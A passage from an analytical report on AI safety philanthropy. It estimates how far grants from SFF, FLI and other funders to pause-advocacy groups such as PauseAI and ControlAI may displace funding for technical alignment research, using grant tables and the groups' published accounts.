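| Total | 19.9 | 34.3 | 63.1 |

The PauseAI row is the most certain. No PauseAI organization appears in the main-round lists for 2024 or 2025. In 2026, PauseAI Global was listed for $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, or about 2.4% of the round, and PauseAI Deutschland was listed for another $38,000 from Tallinn.

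The other rows involve more judgement. Palisade Research runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour, partly to show the results to policymakers and the public. Its $1.8 million for 2026 counts as technical research, as does $2.8 million for Atlas Computing. Without those two, the technical total would be about $15 million. Oath Technologies, with $3.0 million, is in the last row because its entry lists only "general support". Adding Oath and four hardware and security groups to technical research would bring the total to nearly $26 million.

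The boundary between advocacy and governance research is even less clear. The Effective Institutions Project ($2.2 million in 2026) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($1.1 million) both study policy and advise policymakers. The first counts here as governance research and the second as advocacy, but the reverse would also be reasonable. The Center for AI Safety is easier to classify because its lobbying arm is a separate organisation with its own grants.

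The 2026 list also names MIRI as the charity receiving money for two other projects: AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI development, and a mathematical research programme led by Sam Eisenstat. These grants do not fund MIRI's campaigning, so counting every grant listed under its name would overstate the money going to pause advocacy by about $850,000.

If MIRI counts as a pause group, pause advocacy received $1.6 million in 2025 and $1.5 million in 2026, while the round's total nearly doubled. Without MIRI, funding for pause advocacy rose from nothing to $1.5 million. Most of MIRI's 2025 money depended on other donors, though, so the 2026 support was more certain.

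Much of the growth in technical research came from Moskovitz, who joined as a funder in 2026. Tallinn's total barely changed, from $34.3 million in 2025 to $34.1 million in 2026, which makes his choices in the two years easier to compare. His recommendations for technical research rose from $7.7 million to $11.0 million in the year he began funding PauseAI. His recommendations for other policy advocacy fell from $6.3 million to $3.7 million, and those for governance research fell from $8.4 million to $4.7 million.

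So if pause campaigns displaced anything in Tallinn's giving, milder campaigners and policy researchers seem more likely to have lost money than alignment laboratories. Five advocacy groups that shared $3.8 million in 2025, including the AI Policy Institute and the youth-led group Encode, are missing from the 2026 list. But the list names only successful applicants, and some of the five may not have applied. Tallinn's research funding might also have risen further without PauseAI.

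Tallinn also gives outside the main rounds. In 2024 SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications, listed another $16.6 million in grants, including $4 million for the Canadian AI institute Mila. A separate round that year put about $4.1 million into hardware that could enforce limits on AI chips. Neither set of grants includes one to a PauseAI organization.

### Tallinn and Moskovitz compared

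Tallinn's share of the 2026 round was $34.10 million and Moskovitz's was $29.03 million. Tallinn contributed to all 115 grants, funding 45 alone and the other 70 with Moskovitz.

Tallinn and Moskovitz divided their money between the kinds of work in similar ways. Technical research received 32% of Tallinn's money and 31% of Moskovitz's, while PauseAI bodies received 3.1% and 1.7%. But their choices of individual groups look quite different.

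| Recipient, $ thousand | Tallinn 2025 | Tallinn 2026 | Moskovitz 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 548 | 2,201 | 0 |
| FAR AI | 919 | 104 | 771 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,311 | 671 | 3,011 |
| Dovetail | 0 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Palisade Research | 1,133 | 482 | 1,360 |
| Atlas Computing | 0 | 2,049 | 727 |
| James Payor | 202 | 9 | 198 |
| PauseAI Global | 0 | 1,017 | 480 |

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got $2.2 million from Tallinn, almost two thirds of it as a matching pledge, and nothing from Moskovitz. Dovetail, a small group working on the mathematical theory of agents, got 98% of its money from Moskovitz, and Payor's research on formal verification got nearly the same share from him. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, got more than four times as much from Moskovitz as from Tallinn.

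The 2025 figures suggest that the split between funders in 2026 does not mean that Tallinn likes METR and Moskovitz does not, or that Tallinn has lost interest in FAR AI, an alignment research organisation. Payor's work received $202,000 in 2025, all from Tallinn, and $207,000 in 2026, nearly all from Moskovitz. FAR AI's total fell only from $919,000 to $875,000, but Tallinn's part of it fell by almost nine tenths. Tallinn's contribution to the Eisenstat programme also fell, from $593,000 to $65,000, while Moskovitz supplied $435,000.

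Moskovitz's gifts seem to have freed Tallinn's money for other uses. Across those three research recipients, Tallinn's contributions fell by about $1.5 million, while their combined funding fell by only $130,000. He saved more than he gave to the two PauseAI bodies. Moskovitz may therefore have helped pay for pause advocacy indirectly, in addition to the $480,000 he gave in his own name.

These three groups are hand-picked, though, and others show the opposite pattern. Tallinn increased his support for the interpretability group Timaeus from $276,000 to $685,000 even though Moskovitz also gave to it. Different recommenders or changes in the groups' plans could explain either pattern.

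### How much could research have lost?

The $1,497,000 grant to PauseAI Global could have directly reduced the round's funding for technical research by at most 7%. If research had received all of that money instead, it would have had about $21.5 million rather than $20.1 million.

The loss is much smaller relative to funding for the whole field. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and $1.5 million is 0.4% of that. That sum would matter more to a small laboratory, since it would cover the entire 2026 awards to Timaeus and Simplex, another interpretability group.

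The true figure is probably well below the maximum, because most of the alternatives in an SFF round are not technical research. If the PauseAI Global money had gone to the other 2026 grants in proportion to their size, technical research would have received about a third of it, or $490,000.

For the year before, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives a better estimate than a proportional guess. The software used the recommenders' curves to calculate who would have benefited if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. Under the sorting rule above, technical research would have received about a fifth of the first $5 million and a little over a quarter of the full $15 million. Biosecurity and other policy work would have received much of the rest.

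Those shares approximate s, the part of each campaign dollar that research would otherwise have received. They suggest that a $1.5 million grant to a pause group, made from a fixed budget, takes around $300,000 to $400,000 from technical research. The estimate is rough for 2026 because the simulation used Tallinn's 2025 preferences and a different set of recommenders. If the budget grew to accommodate PauseAI, research would lose less.

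All these figures concern a single grant. The $1.5 million maximum excludes gifts from pause advocacy's other donors and PauseAI's other income. Donors who see Tallinn and Moskovitz backing a campaign may also give it money that would have gone to research. The maximum excludes that money too, along with anything the campaign brings in for research.

### Complaints about the process

Some of the 2026 recommenders think the process works badly. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), which Zach Stein-Perlman, one of them, wrote before the funders decided, describes buggy software, overlong applications and far more work than the promised 30 hours. He guessed that the grants would probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

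An experienced recommender had drawn curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. Mistakes like this make the curves less trustworthy. They move money from large organisations to small ones without anyone deciding to, and the published list of grants would not reveal them.

Stein-Perlman also thinks recommenders pay too little attention to what other funders would do. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, fully funds some groups, and he says it is often happy for more flexible donors to support projects it cannot. If Good Ventures would have covered a research group anyway, giving Tallinn's money to that group adds little to research, so little is lost when SFF gives the money to a pause campaign instead.

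SFC replied with corrections. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and the software did let them divide up the work. Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, which answers part of the complaint about speed. After Stein-Perlman said that the software had deleted his changes, SFC checked its logs and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. Another recommender from the same round agreed with his criticism.

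The reply did not address his remark that SFF had tried confusing eligibility rules, some of them meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. He thought these rules wasted evaluators' time and risked missing good grants. If he is right about their purpose, SFF was deliberately limiting advocacy funding, and advocacy's share of the 2026 round is a poor guide to what the recommenders would have chosen without the rules.

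### The grants SFC declined

The dispute became more public in September. In an update quoted by Manifund, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged "backlash from some Evaluators" and said that SFC had not facilitated some grants they recommended. According to Manifund, SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

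SFC has not named the grants it declined. A group's absence from the list does not show that SFC declined it, since the group may not have applied or the recommenders may have passed it over. The PauseAI Global grant went through, so the policy does not exclude every group that wants a pause. SFF's objections also extend beyond campaigners. In October it withdrew a recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over public statements that it called "objectionable".

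To help decide which grants to decline, SFC invited groups it had funded or worked with to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The panel has no formal power, although SFC first told speculators and recommenders that it could approve or veto grants. Ashkie has since called this a miscommunication and taken responsibility for it.

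Nine organisations took part, and four have agreed to be named: three that do technical research (the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR AI) and a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation together received $2.4 million in the same round, so at least some advisers were judging proposals that competed with their own.

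That gives research groups possible influence over campaigns' funding, the reverse of the usual complaint that campaigns draw money from research. It is unknown whether they used it against any campaign, because SFC tells recommenders only how many opinions were positive or negative and shares each organisation's answers only with SFC staff and the funders. Declining a campaign's grant would not necessarily have helped research, since the money could have gone to any other applicant or stayed with the donor. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if "AI-related chaos" increases.

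## What the other large funders pay for

Research funding outside SFF rose steeply while the pause campaigns were growing. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

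### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund has compiled figures for most of the field's funders. Besides Coefficient Giving, the large funders include Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, mostly supports academics.

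| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 expected, $ million | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its plan for AI and biosecurity together |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An outside estimate |
| Longview | 60 | 200 | A target it has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | up to 100 | A ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis | not published | 100 | Money it hopes to "mobilize" |
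| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | An outside estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its first round, with no results published by November |

The columns add up to $509 million and about $1.7 billion. The second total is much less reliable, because nearly all of it was planned or guessed when Manifund last updated its figures on 1 November. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people as well as model safety, but it had still not published a list. Macroscopic's ceiling includes money for animal welfare. Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million by August, but its $100 million in actual grants is a goal for 2027. Plans in this field are not always carried out. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have appeared.

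Coefficient Giving's two figures cover different things. The $409 million for 2025 is the sum of its published grants from two funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million). The $1 billion comes from a recruitment page, where Coefficient Giving said it expected to move about that much across AI safety research, AI governance and policy, field-building and biosecurity. The September update appears to give a higher forecast, of more than $1 billion without counting biosecurity or policy.

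Even a deliberately low estimate shows growth. Suppose the $1 billion covers everything and $150 million of it goes to biosecurity, which had already received more than that by September. Suppose Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences only repeat their 2025 giving and the other three give nothing. The 2026 total would then be $950 million, nearly twice the 2025 figure.

The table leaves out several smaller funders, partly to avoid counting the same money twice. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, expects to give away about $11 million in 2026, but Coefficient Giving is one of its main backers. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons is in the table, but much of its money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so it is mostly a new way for existing donors to give.

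Adding the funding that research groups announce to the funders' totals would also count money twice. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI that year, about 3% of the total. A research group with backers like these would lose very little of its funding if SFF withdrew its support.

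### The largest research grants

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution runs experiments and works on the theory of alignment, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to decide and is Resolution's only initial funder. The grant includes a small budget for funding other researchers.

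Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. A new institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety received an initial $10 million. Coefficient Giving also renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. Epoch measures AI progress and does little alignment research in the strict sense, so a count of alignment money should probably exclude that grant.

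These sums will take years to reach the researchers. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, one third of the three-year commitment. The jump from $351 million to $1 billion therefore exaggerates the change in what research groups can spend in a given year. If every commitment were spent evenly over the year it was made and the year after, spending would still well over double, from about $260 million in 2025 to $676 million in 2026.

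### Grantmakers' time

In the earlier model, a foundation with a fixed AI budget must cut something to support a campaign, while a foundation that funds everything above a certain standard does not. Coefficient Giving looks much more like the second kind. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes Good Ventures as eager to give faster. In September the organisation said it would keep growing as long as it found opportunities worth backing, and that staff time was its main constraint.

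*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. It says that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually "just sit in an account". Coefficient Giving has an incentive to make the job sound important in a recruitment post, but the claim fits what the organisation has said elsewhere.

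If time is the scarce resource, displacement depends little on the size of a grant. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in 2,000 working hours averages $15,000 an hour. If she spends 40 hours investigating a pause group, she puts off about $600,000 of other grants, whether she gives the group $200,000, $2 million or nothing. So s could be as high as 3 for the $200,000 grant, but at most 0.3 for the $2 million grant.

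She may still give the postponed money to research next year, but the delay does some harm. Coefficient Giving believes that money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time and very powerful AI may arrive soon.

### What Coefficient Giving funds in policy

Coefficient Giving funds a good deal of policy work. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited projects in policy, law, international coordination and technical governance. It has also explicitly funded advocacy. An old Open Philanthropy grants list includes $580,236 to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The entry doesn't mention a pause, so the grant counts as AI policy advocacy other than pause advocacy.

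The policy side is expanding. Caleb Watney has taken over the American portfolio from Luke Muehlhauser and is building a new team. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* lists the team's aims as building institutions, supporting lasting bipartisan coalitions and strengthening the organisations best placed to shape AI. Each new grantmaker would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, so a team of five could allocate more than $100 million. If the team ever funded pause advocacy, the money would most likely be diverted from think tanks and groups that lobby for milder rules.

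None of these statements mentions a grant to PauseAI or ControlAI. The public database is too incomplete to show whether there has been one. Manifund points out that the Resolution grant isn't in it either.

Coefficient Giving has not explained its position on pause groups specifically. The fullest account of its refusals is in *lukeprog's quick takes*, which Muehlhauser wrote when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. He wanted to correct what he saw as growing misconceptions about its AI grants. He said it had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that some useful work was impossible for it or did not suit its strengths. He said outsiders could not infer its reasons from a refusal because it turned down the vast majority of what it saw. He also thought Good Ventures was the wrong funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

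This is plausible, but it would explain almost any decision. The new policy team's aims suggest a more specific reason. A funder that wants Republicans and Democrats to work together on AI for years may think that a demand to halt development would make its other grantees' work harder. It may also think the campaigns will fail. Either belief would lead it not to fund pause groups, even if it had no wish to protect AI companies.

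### Stakes in AI companies

Some pause campaigners don't believe strategy is the real reason funders turn them away. They argue that the field's donors and grantmakers have money in AI companies or personal ties to them, and so reject groups whose goal would hurt those companies. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. The argument doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, because people who mostly know and like the staff of an AI company may find a campaign against it unreasonable without ever asking themselves why.

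A refusal is weak evidence that a funder is biased against pause groups. Suppose an unbiased funder turns down 90% of applicants and a biased one turns down every pause group. One refusal multiplies the odds of bias by only about 1.1. Nine independent refusals would multiply them by 2.6, but the same few people, with the same strategy, usually make all nine decisions, so the true figure is lower.

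In October 2026, Coefficient Giving answered part of the charge by deciding that it would, by default, give away any shares it received from its new investments in for-profit companies working on AI safety and biosecurity. The shares go straight to a charity that buys mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says this is meant to keep the AI policy work "credibly independent". Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would normally keep a financial interest in the companies. The sums may be large, since Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies before the end of 2027.

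The policy covers only shares that Coefficient Giving acquires through its own investments, while the campaigners are more worried about what its donors own and whom its staff know. It also does nothing about future donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the organisation a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of two main vehicles for giving away fortunes made in AI. An organisation that hopes to advise those executives has a reason to avoid funding protests against them, even if it owns no shares.

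Some evidence counts against the simple charge that conflicts of interest keep funders from supporting pause groups. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two donors with the most obvious exposure, together gave PauseAI Global about $1.5 million in 2026. SFF's recommenders drew up the choices, so the grant is weaker evidence of the two men's views than a personal cheque would be, but either could have struck it out. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees, and the three grantees it names are a legal institute's European team, a safety hub in Singapore and a governance think tank. If conflicts of interest were the only obstacle, one might expect a pause group among them, though three grantees are a small sample.

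If the campaigners are right that Coefficient Giving avoids them for bad reasons, then the field's largest funder is giving them nothing, and the campaigns are not directly displacing any of its research money. They could still displace research money indirectly, because Coefficient Giving's support for a laboratory may free Tallinn to spend on campaigns instead. For example, SFF gave Epoch $451,000 in the same month that Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million, so losing the SFF grant would have made little difference to Epoch.

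A pause might also affect research by reducing donors' wealth. The Next Web points out more generally that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same few companies. Chen asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low. If a $10 billion foundation held half its assets in such companies, an 80% fall in their value would cost it $4 billion. A successful pause campaign could be one cause of such a fall.

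In the earlier model, a pause that adds a sixth year raises the work of 500 researchers from 2,500 to 3,000 researcher-years. If the pause also makes donors poorer and the field can pay only 400 researchers over the whole period, the total is 2,400, less than with no pause. The break-even point is about 417 researchers, a cut of one sixth. Funders with large cash reserves could prevent such a cut by paying for several years in advance.

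### Money from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026, so many people who work on AI can now give away large sums. Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI flotations would together create $370 billion of new wealth set aside for giving, Semafor reports. Only part of that would be given away in any one year, and most of it may go to other causes. Even so, 1% of it would be $3.7 billion, more than twice the expected 2026 total for the seven funders in the table.

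Funders and research groups are already preparing for new money. Coefficient Giving cites the expected funding as one reason to build up the field now. Resolution hopes eventually to raise larger sums from several sources, and says either the OpenAI Foundation or the Anthropic listing could bring an influx.

Anthropic's corporate gifts are easier to trace than its employees'. According to The Next Web, the company has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, neither of which is a grant for pause advocacy. It is not publicly known whether any employee's money reaches pause groups. Wealthy Americans often give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which they can recommend gifts to charities. The public then learns the donor's name only if the donor or the charity publishes it. Epoch names three such donors, but it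 lists only gifts of $70,000 or more.

An Anthropic employee who wants a pause will lose money if she keeps her shares and the campaign for a pause succeeds. She can remove this conflict by first selling the shares or moving them into a charitable account that sells them. Some employees may also prefer to fund research because it resembles their own work, and their donations would then add to research funding without any campaign having brought them in.

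### The Long-Term Future Fund

One long-standing source of research money, the Long-Term Future Fund, did shrink. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and specialised in small grants, many to individuals. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, totalling $1.2 million, and its parent body, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026.

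Manifund reports that the outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and "policy-adjacent" work. "Policy-adjacent" could mean campaigning or a legal scholar's salary, and the managers did not single out pause advocacy. Grants to individuals and companies need not involve policy at all. The closure is therefore poor evidence that campaigns deprived researchers of a funder. At most, a host organisation's unease about policy grants may have helped to end a fund that researchers also relied on.

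Much of the money went to similar work. Of the $3.7 million left, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund focuses mainly on technical safety and AI governance, and it is trying to raise more money. Several of the old managers are continuing part-time elsewhere. BlueDot has made more than 1,200 small grants, worth about $9 million in total, including grants of up to $200,000 each for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time.

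A researcher who applied for a small grant in 2025 may have found very little money available, even though Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments that year. A few very large grants make up most of the field's total funding, so the total can rise by hundreds of millions of dollars while an independent researcher who needs $50,000 has no funder to apply to.

### Where the growth came from

About two thirds of the expected increase between 2025 and 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, all of which predate PauseAI. That is some evidence against a large m, the new research money that each dollar of campaigning attracts. If the campaigns were bringing in donors on a large scale, more of the growth should come from people new to the field. A few donors are new, such as the German investor Jan Beckers, who in September 2026 committed €50 million over three to seven years,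 although his foundation dates from 2023 and was already supporting safety groups.

Coefficient Giving says it is speeding up because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and its staff's daily use of the technology. It does not mention protests or briefings for legislators, though these could still have had some influence. A donor may take a danger more seriously once politicians are talking about it, and may not remember later what changed her mind.

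The rising totals rule out the version of the complaint in which research budgets are shrinking as donors move to campaigns. But they are very weak evidence of how much of the campaigns' money would otherwise have gone to research. If ControlAI raised the full $50 million a year it is seeking, and 60% of that would otherwise have gone to alignment research, research would lose $30 million a year, enough to run a group the size of FAR AI. If the entire loss came out of Coefficient Giving's research commitments for 2026, they would total about $970 million instead of $1 billion, and either figure would be nearly three times the previous year's.

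## The campaign groups' accounts and political donations

How much of the pause campaigns' money would otherwise have gone to research depends on who gives it. Some donors named in the groups' accounts also fund alignment research and another has given up on it, but many others are unnamed.

### PauseAI Global and FLI

PauseAI Global has reported income of about €715,000 from 2023 to the end of 2025. FLI gave €422,961 of this, or 59%, in 2025 alone. SFF's grant of almost $1.5 million in 2026 was nearly twice as much as the group had received until then.

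The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funds research as well as campaigns. According to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, it gave $26.7 million to other charities that year and spent $17.6 million on its own programmes. Its gift to PauseAI Global, about $490,000 at $1.15 to the euro, was less than 2% of the grants. FLI spent about twelve times the amount of that gift on marketing and communications.

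If FLI had spread the $490,000 it gave PauseAI across its work in the usual proportions, 60% would have gone to other charities, only some of which do alignment research. But FLI would probably have funded another campaign group or more of its own publicity. So s, the share of this gift that alignment research would otherwise have received, is likely to be well below 0.6.

Whether FLI's gift to PauseAI displaced other spending also depends on how FLI is funded. The Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, nearly all of its income. FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board. Everyone else gave about $37,000 in total, and FLI did no fundraising. If the foundation gives a fixed sum each year, FLI had to give up something else to fund PauseAI. If the foundation tops FLI up as needed, the gift displaced nothing in 2025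 but left slightly less for later. FLI ended the year with $2.9 million in cash, enough for about three weeks' spending, which seems to fit topping up better than a fixed sum.

The other €292,000 of PauseAI Global's income is harder to trace. One donor who gave $90,000 to PauseAI US in late 2024 said he intended to give PauseAI Global a similar amount, which would account for more than a quarter of that €292,000. The foundation's first formal accounts cover February 2024 to the end of 2025, which PauseAI treats as a single financial year.

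PauseAI lists a Google Ads grant worth $10,000 a month among its achievements. Google gives charities these grants as free advertising, so an alignment laboratory could not have used one to pay a researcher.

### PauseAI US after SFF turned it down

PauseAI US received speculation grants from SFF in 2024 but nothing in the main round. This surprised Elmore, who had done little fundraising until then. By November, PauseAI US had only enough money to last until the end of the year. It was spending most of its budget on salaries, which came to $260,000 a year. Elmore asked the public for $150,000 to keep the group running until the middle of 2025.

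The largest publicly recorded response was a $90,000 gift, which the donor made as a single bitcoin. He said he was disappointed that the big AI safety funders still concentrated on alignment research, which he did not expect to succeed in time. If he meant what he said, almost none of his gift would otherwise have gone to alignment research. He wanted other millionaires to do the same, though it is unclear how many did.

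A donor like this may not be visible in grant records. Grantable's summary of IRS filings shows one grant to PauseAI US in 2024, for $100,000, from Manifold for Charity, the legal name of the grants platform Manifund. The grant's stated purpose, "PauseAI US 2025 through Q2", matches Elmore's appeal, so most of the money very probably came from the bitcoin donation. Anyone classifying donors by name would have attributed the money to a platform that also funds alignment research, even though the person who chose the recipient had given up on such research.

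PauseAI US reported income of about $288,000 and expenses of $249,000 on its tax return for 2024. The Manifund money was about a third of that income. An unknown part of the rest came from the speculation grants, whose donor certainly funds research.

Elmore also sought support from people who give much less. PauseAI US entered the Donation Election, in which EA Forum users vote on how to divide a pot of money among charities. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore told voters that the group's closest competitor seemed to be the Animal Welfare Fund. This is weak evidence that pause campaigns compete with causes far from AI, although the totals do not show what PauseAI US's supporters would have picked second.

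Small gifts have not replaced institutional money. When PauseAI US asked for $10,000 to buy software for tracking supporters' calls to politicians, nine people gave $6,375. FLI gave the group $200,000 in May 2026, more than thirty times that amount, so PauseAI US again depends partly on a funder that also pays for research.

### Anonymous gifts to PauseAI UK

PauseAI UK had no donors of its own until 2026, because PauseAI Global paid its costs. Under a new federal structure, each national chapter raises its own money, and *One year of PauseAI UK* said the old support would run out at the end of June. In a later appeal, PauseAI UK reported that it had raised about £13,000 from individuals in two months and had around three months' money left. At that rate it would raise about £78,000 a year, £22,000 less than its costs of £100,000.

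Larger donors are available, but many want to stay anonymous. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, says much of the money now on offer comes only on condition that the donor is not publicly named. He would prefer to publish every gift but has decided to accept this money.

The group checks who its donors are. Anyone giving more than £1,000 must provide a name, email address and country of residence. Anyone giving more than £10,000 must also say where the money came from, whether anyone else is behind it, and whether they have large financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the donation. One of its four members is an alignment researcher. PauseAI UK applies similar checks when an adviser recommends a gift, since some advisers have great influence over their clients.

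These rules protect against a company secretly paying for protests against its competitors, but they do not help measure displacement. PauseAI UK does not ask donors what else they fund or what they would have done with the money, so even its board could not work out s from their answers.

Miller's list of reasons for anonymity gives a clue to what else the donors might fund. He suggests that some may also want to support think tanks and lobbyists who avoid any association with street protest, and that others may work for AI companies and fear their employers' reaction. Donors who also support think tanks and lobbyists are probably choosing between kinds of policy work, but an AI company's employee could just as easily be someone who would otherwise fund alignment research.

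### ControlAI's budget and donors

ControlAI is probably the largest of the four groups and the least open about its income. In April 2026 it published a target of $50 million a year. Miotti and colleagues call this a rough figure and say it could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. They estimate that with $500 million a year, the chance of a ban would be about 30%.

ControlAI's plan allows only a crude estimate of its present budget. The group had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. If each cost an average of $150,000, staff costs would be at most $2.3 million. Miotti and colleagues expect $16 million of advertising to increase the group's American audience about tenfold, which suggests it now spends at most about $1.6 million on advertising. Together, these upper limits come to about $4 million.

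A higher figure comes from the discussion under *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the LessWrong version of the plan. A member of ControlAI's team wrote there that the group could grow by two orders of magnitude. If that would bring its annual budget to between $500 million and $1 billion, the largest budgets in the plan, its current budget is $5 million to $10 million. A range of $4 million to $10 million a year therefore seems reasonable, and the $50 million target is five to twelve times that.

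The only donor named in an official record is Secure Future Research. ControlAI's Washington entity had to declare its donations when it registered to lobby in Germany, and the Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists one gift of €110,001 to €120,000 as the entity's entire declared donation income for February to December 2025. Secure Future Research sounds like a research body, but its gift was for general running costs, and the entry does not give the source of the money. Most of ControlAI's income presumably goes to its British company.

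ControlAI invites individuals to get in touch if they are considering giving $100,000 or more, and in April it was not set up to take smaller gifts. Few people can give that much to a cause without a tax deduction, and research organisations also approach those who can and who worry about superintelligence. So s is likely to be higher for ControlAI than for a group that relies on small donations.

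A commenter on the LessWrong post urged ControlAI to seek monthly donations of $10 to $20 from hundreds of thousands of people. ControlAI has about 180,000 email subscribers, and around 2% of them contact a politician when asked. If 2% also gave $15 a month, ControlAI would receive about $650,000 a year, nearly all of it from people who have probably never heard of an alignment laboratory. That is a small fraction of $50 million, but more than twice what PauseAI US raised in 2024.

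Little of the $50 million would go to research. Miotti and colleagues plan to spend it on briefings, advertising, organising supporters and drafting policy. With $500 million, they would also like to fund other organisations, but they have in mind groups that speak openly about superintelligence or work on international coordination.

### How much research may have lost

The table sorts the traceable income, converted at $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound. It is missing PauseAI US's income for 2025 and nearly all of ControlAI's.

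| Income, $ thousand | Total | Donors who fund research | Donors who reject research | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global, 2023–2025 | 822 | 486 | 0 | 336 |
| PauseAI Global, SFF grant 2026 | 1,497 | 1,497 | 0 | 0 |
| PauseAI US, 2024 | 288 | 0 | 90 | 198 |
| PauseAI US, FLI grant 2026 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| PauseAI UK, own fundraising 2026 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| ControlAI's US entity, 2025 | 132 | 0 | 0 | 132 |

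The zero under research donors for PauseAI US in 2024 is too low because its speculation grants are in the "unknown" column. The bitcoin donor is the only person in the "reject" column, and he may have supported research at another time.

The three PauseAI groups received $2.8 million in total, at least 77% of it from donors who also fund research. The share was about 44% before 2026 and rose sharply with the SFF grant. PauseAI has therefore come to rely more on donors to alignment research as it has grown. If it were mainly finding new donors, one would expect the opposite.

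Research could have lost anywhere from nothing to $2.7 million, which is all the income except the bitcoin. The evidence on individual donors narrows this range. SFF's simulation for 2025 suggests a loss of $300,000 to $400,000 from its grant, if the budget was fixed. FLI's two gifts total $686,000, and at most 60% of that, about $410,000, would have gone to research if FLI had followed its usual pattern. The unknown money adds between nothing and $275,000, assuming that no more than half of it would otherwise have gone to research.

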